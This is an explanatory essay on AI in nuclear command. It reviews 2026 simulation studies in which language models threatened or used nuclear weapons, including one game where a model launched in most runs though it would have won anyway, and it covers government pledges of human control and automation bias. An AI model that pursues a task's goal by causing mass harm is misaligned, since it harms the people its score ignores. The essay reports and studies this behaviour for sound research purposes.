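Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* imagines AI in charge during the Cuban missile crisis, Stanislav Petrov's satellite alarm and the Able Archer exercise of 1983. It argues that a machine trained on the doctrines of the day might have started a war each time. In 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba, but he chose a blockade and secret diplomacy. During Able Archer, Soviet forces reportedly readied real nuclear weapons. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding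 in kind, but an AI following standard procedure would probably have recommended an alert.

The essay's exercise did not involve running a model. Its result follows largely from the assumption that a machine would obey doctrine while a wise person would not. Most of the people around Kennedy gave the advice that the essay attributes to the machine. In its account of 1983, the essay also assumes that Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation, but Pavel Podvig's research suggests that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before retaliating.

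Running the test today would be difficult for a different reason. A current model's training data includes accounts of how these crises ended, so a good answer might come from memory. Researchers have therefore tested models on invented crises.

### Language models in simulated crises

Three 2026 studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in very different simulated crises. How often it used nuclear weapons depended heavily on how the researchers set up each simulation.

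Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a secret action, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used at least tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

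The models threatened destruction far more often than they carried it out. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because Payne had programmed random accidents that sometimes made an action more extreme than the player intended. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a broad nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

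Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in short crisis scenarios. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

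*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. The model's instructions did not mention civilians and said that its leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched the weapons in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was certain to win without them.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned of a machine that would win by the rules of a war game while destroying what its owners valued. Touchent's game comes close to that, since its score didn't count deaths. The game is weak evidence about real advice, because a player who removes a piece in a board game hasn't killed anyone. But real users also leave things out of their questions, and they may not notice.

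Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese runs. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was told to write its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often raised the moral consequences of an attack unprompted. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gaps are too wide to be chance. Designers would be unlikely to think of making the language of a model's notes a safety requirement.

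The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a common setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. An engineer could reduce the randomness to get steadier answers, but they would not necessarily be more restrained. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

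None of the studies compared the models with people facing the same scenarios, so they can't show whether officials would do better. Companies have also released newer models since then. The lasting finding is that one model's behaviour can differ greatly between tests, so a good result on any single test is poor evidence of how the model would behave in a crisis.

### What governments have promised

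According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war, a reasonable reading that goes slightly beyond the words. The statement set up no inspections and did not define human control.

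American law is similarly limited. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This policy would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but it carries no penalty and leaves room for AI to assess warnings or recommend a response.

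In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. As he described it, the agreement is broader than the 2024 promise because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker, because "involved" could mean very little and no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

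### When the person in the loop can only agree

All these promises depend on a person catching a machine's mistakes. The crews of 1988 and 2003 had the authority to hold fire, but very little time to use it. By General Crist's estimate, Captain Rogers had less than a minute to decide, while also directing a gun battle. The Patriot crew had about a minute to question a classification they had been trained to trust. A president might have several minutes, but would have to judge a far more complicated situation with less practice.

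Automation bias is researchers' term for excessive trust in a computer. It can result from a machine's good record as well as from laziness. A hypothetical warning system that judges seven odd signals a day and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 judgments would make that mistake about once in 39 years. An officer could serve an entire career without seeing a false alarm, so doubting the system when it reported an attack would seem foolish. Yet if real attacks are rarer than false alarms, the report is probably false. The system's excellent record comes almost entirely from harmless signals, so it provides little evidence that a reported attack is real.

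Planting false attacks in exercises would give officers practice at catching errors. It might also teach them to mistake a real attack for a drill, and the false data could enter live warning systems, as test data have done more than once.

Giving people more control is not always safer. On the *Vincennes*, the computer had the correct altitude, but the crew in effect overrode it without looking. For nuclear weapons, a sensible rule would let either the person or the machine stop a launch but never let the machine start one. Brookings leaves room for such a rule when it suggests that AI could serve as a check on human judgment. But a faulty machine might block a justified retaliation, so a military that fears a surprise attack may not accept the rule.

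Officers also need a separate source of information to check a warning against. In 1979 and 1980, they rejected NORAD's false warnings because they could compare them with data directly from the satellites and radars. An AI system that merges those data, summarises them and recommends a response could save several minutes, but an officer who doubted the summary might then be able to check it only by asking the same system again.
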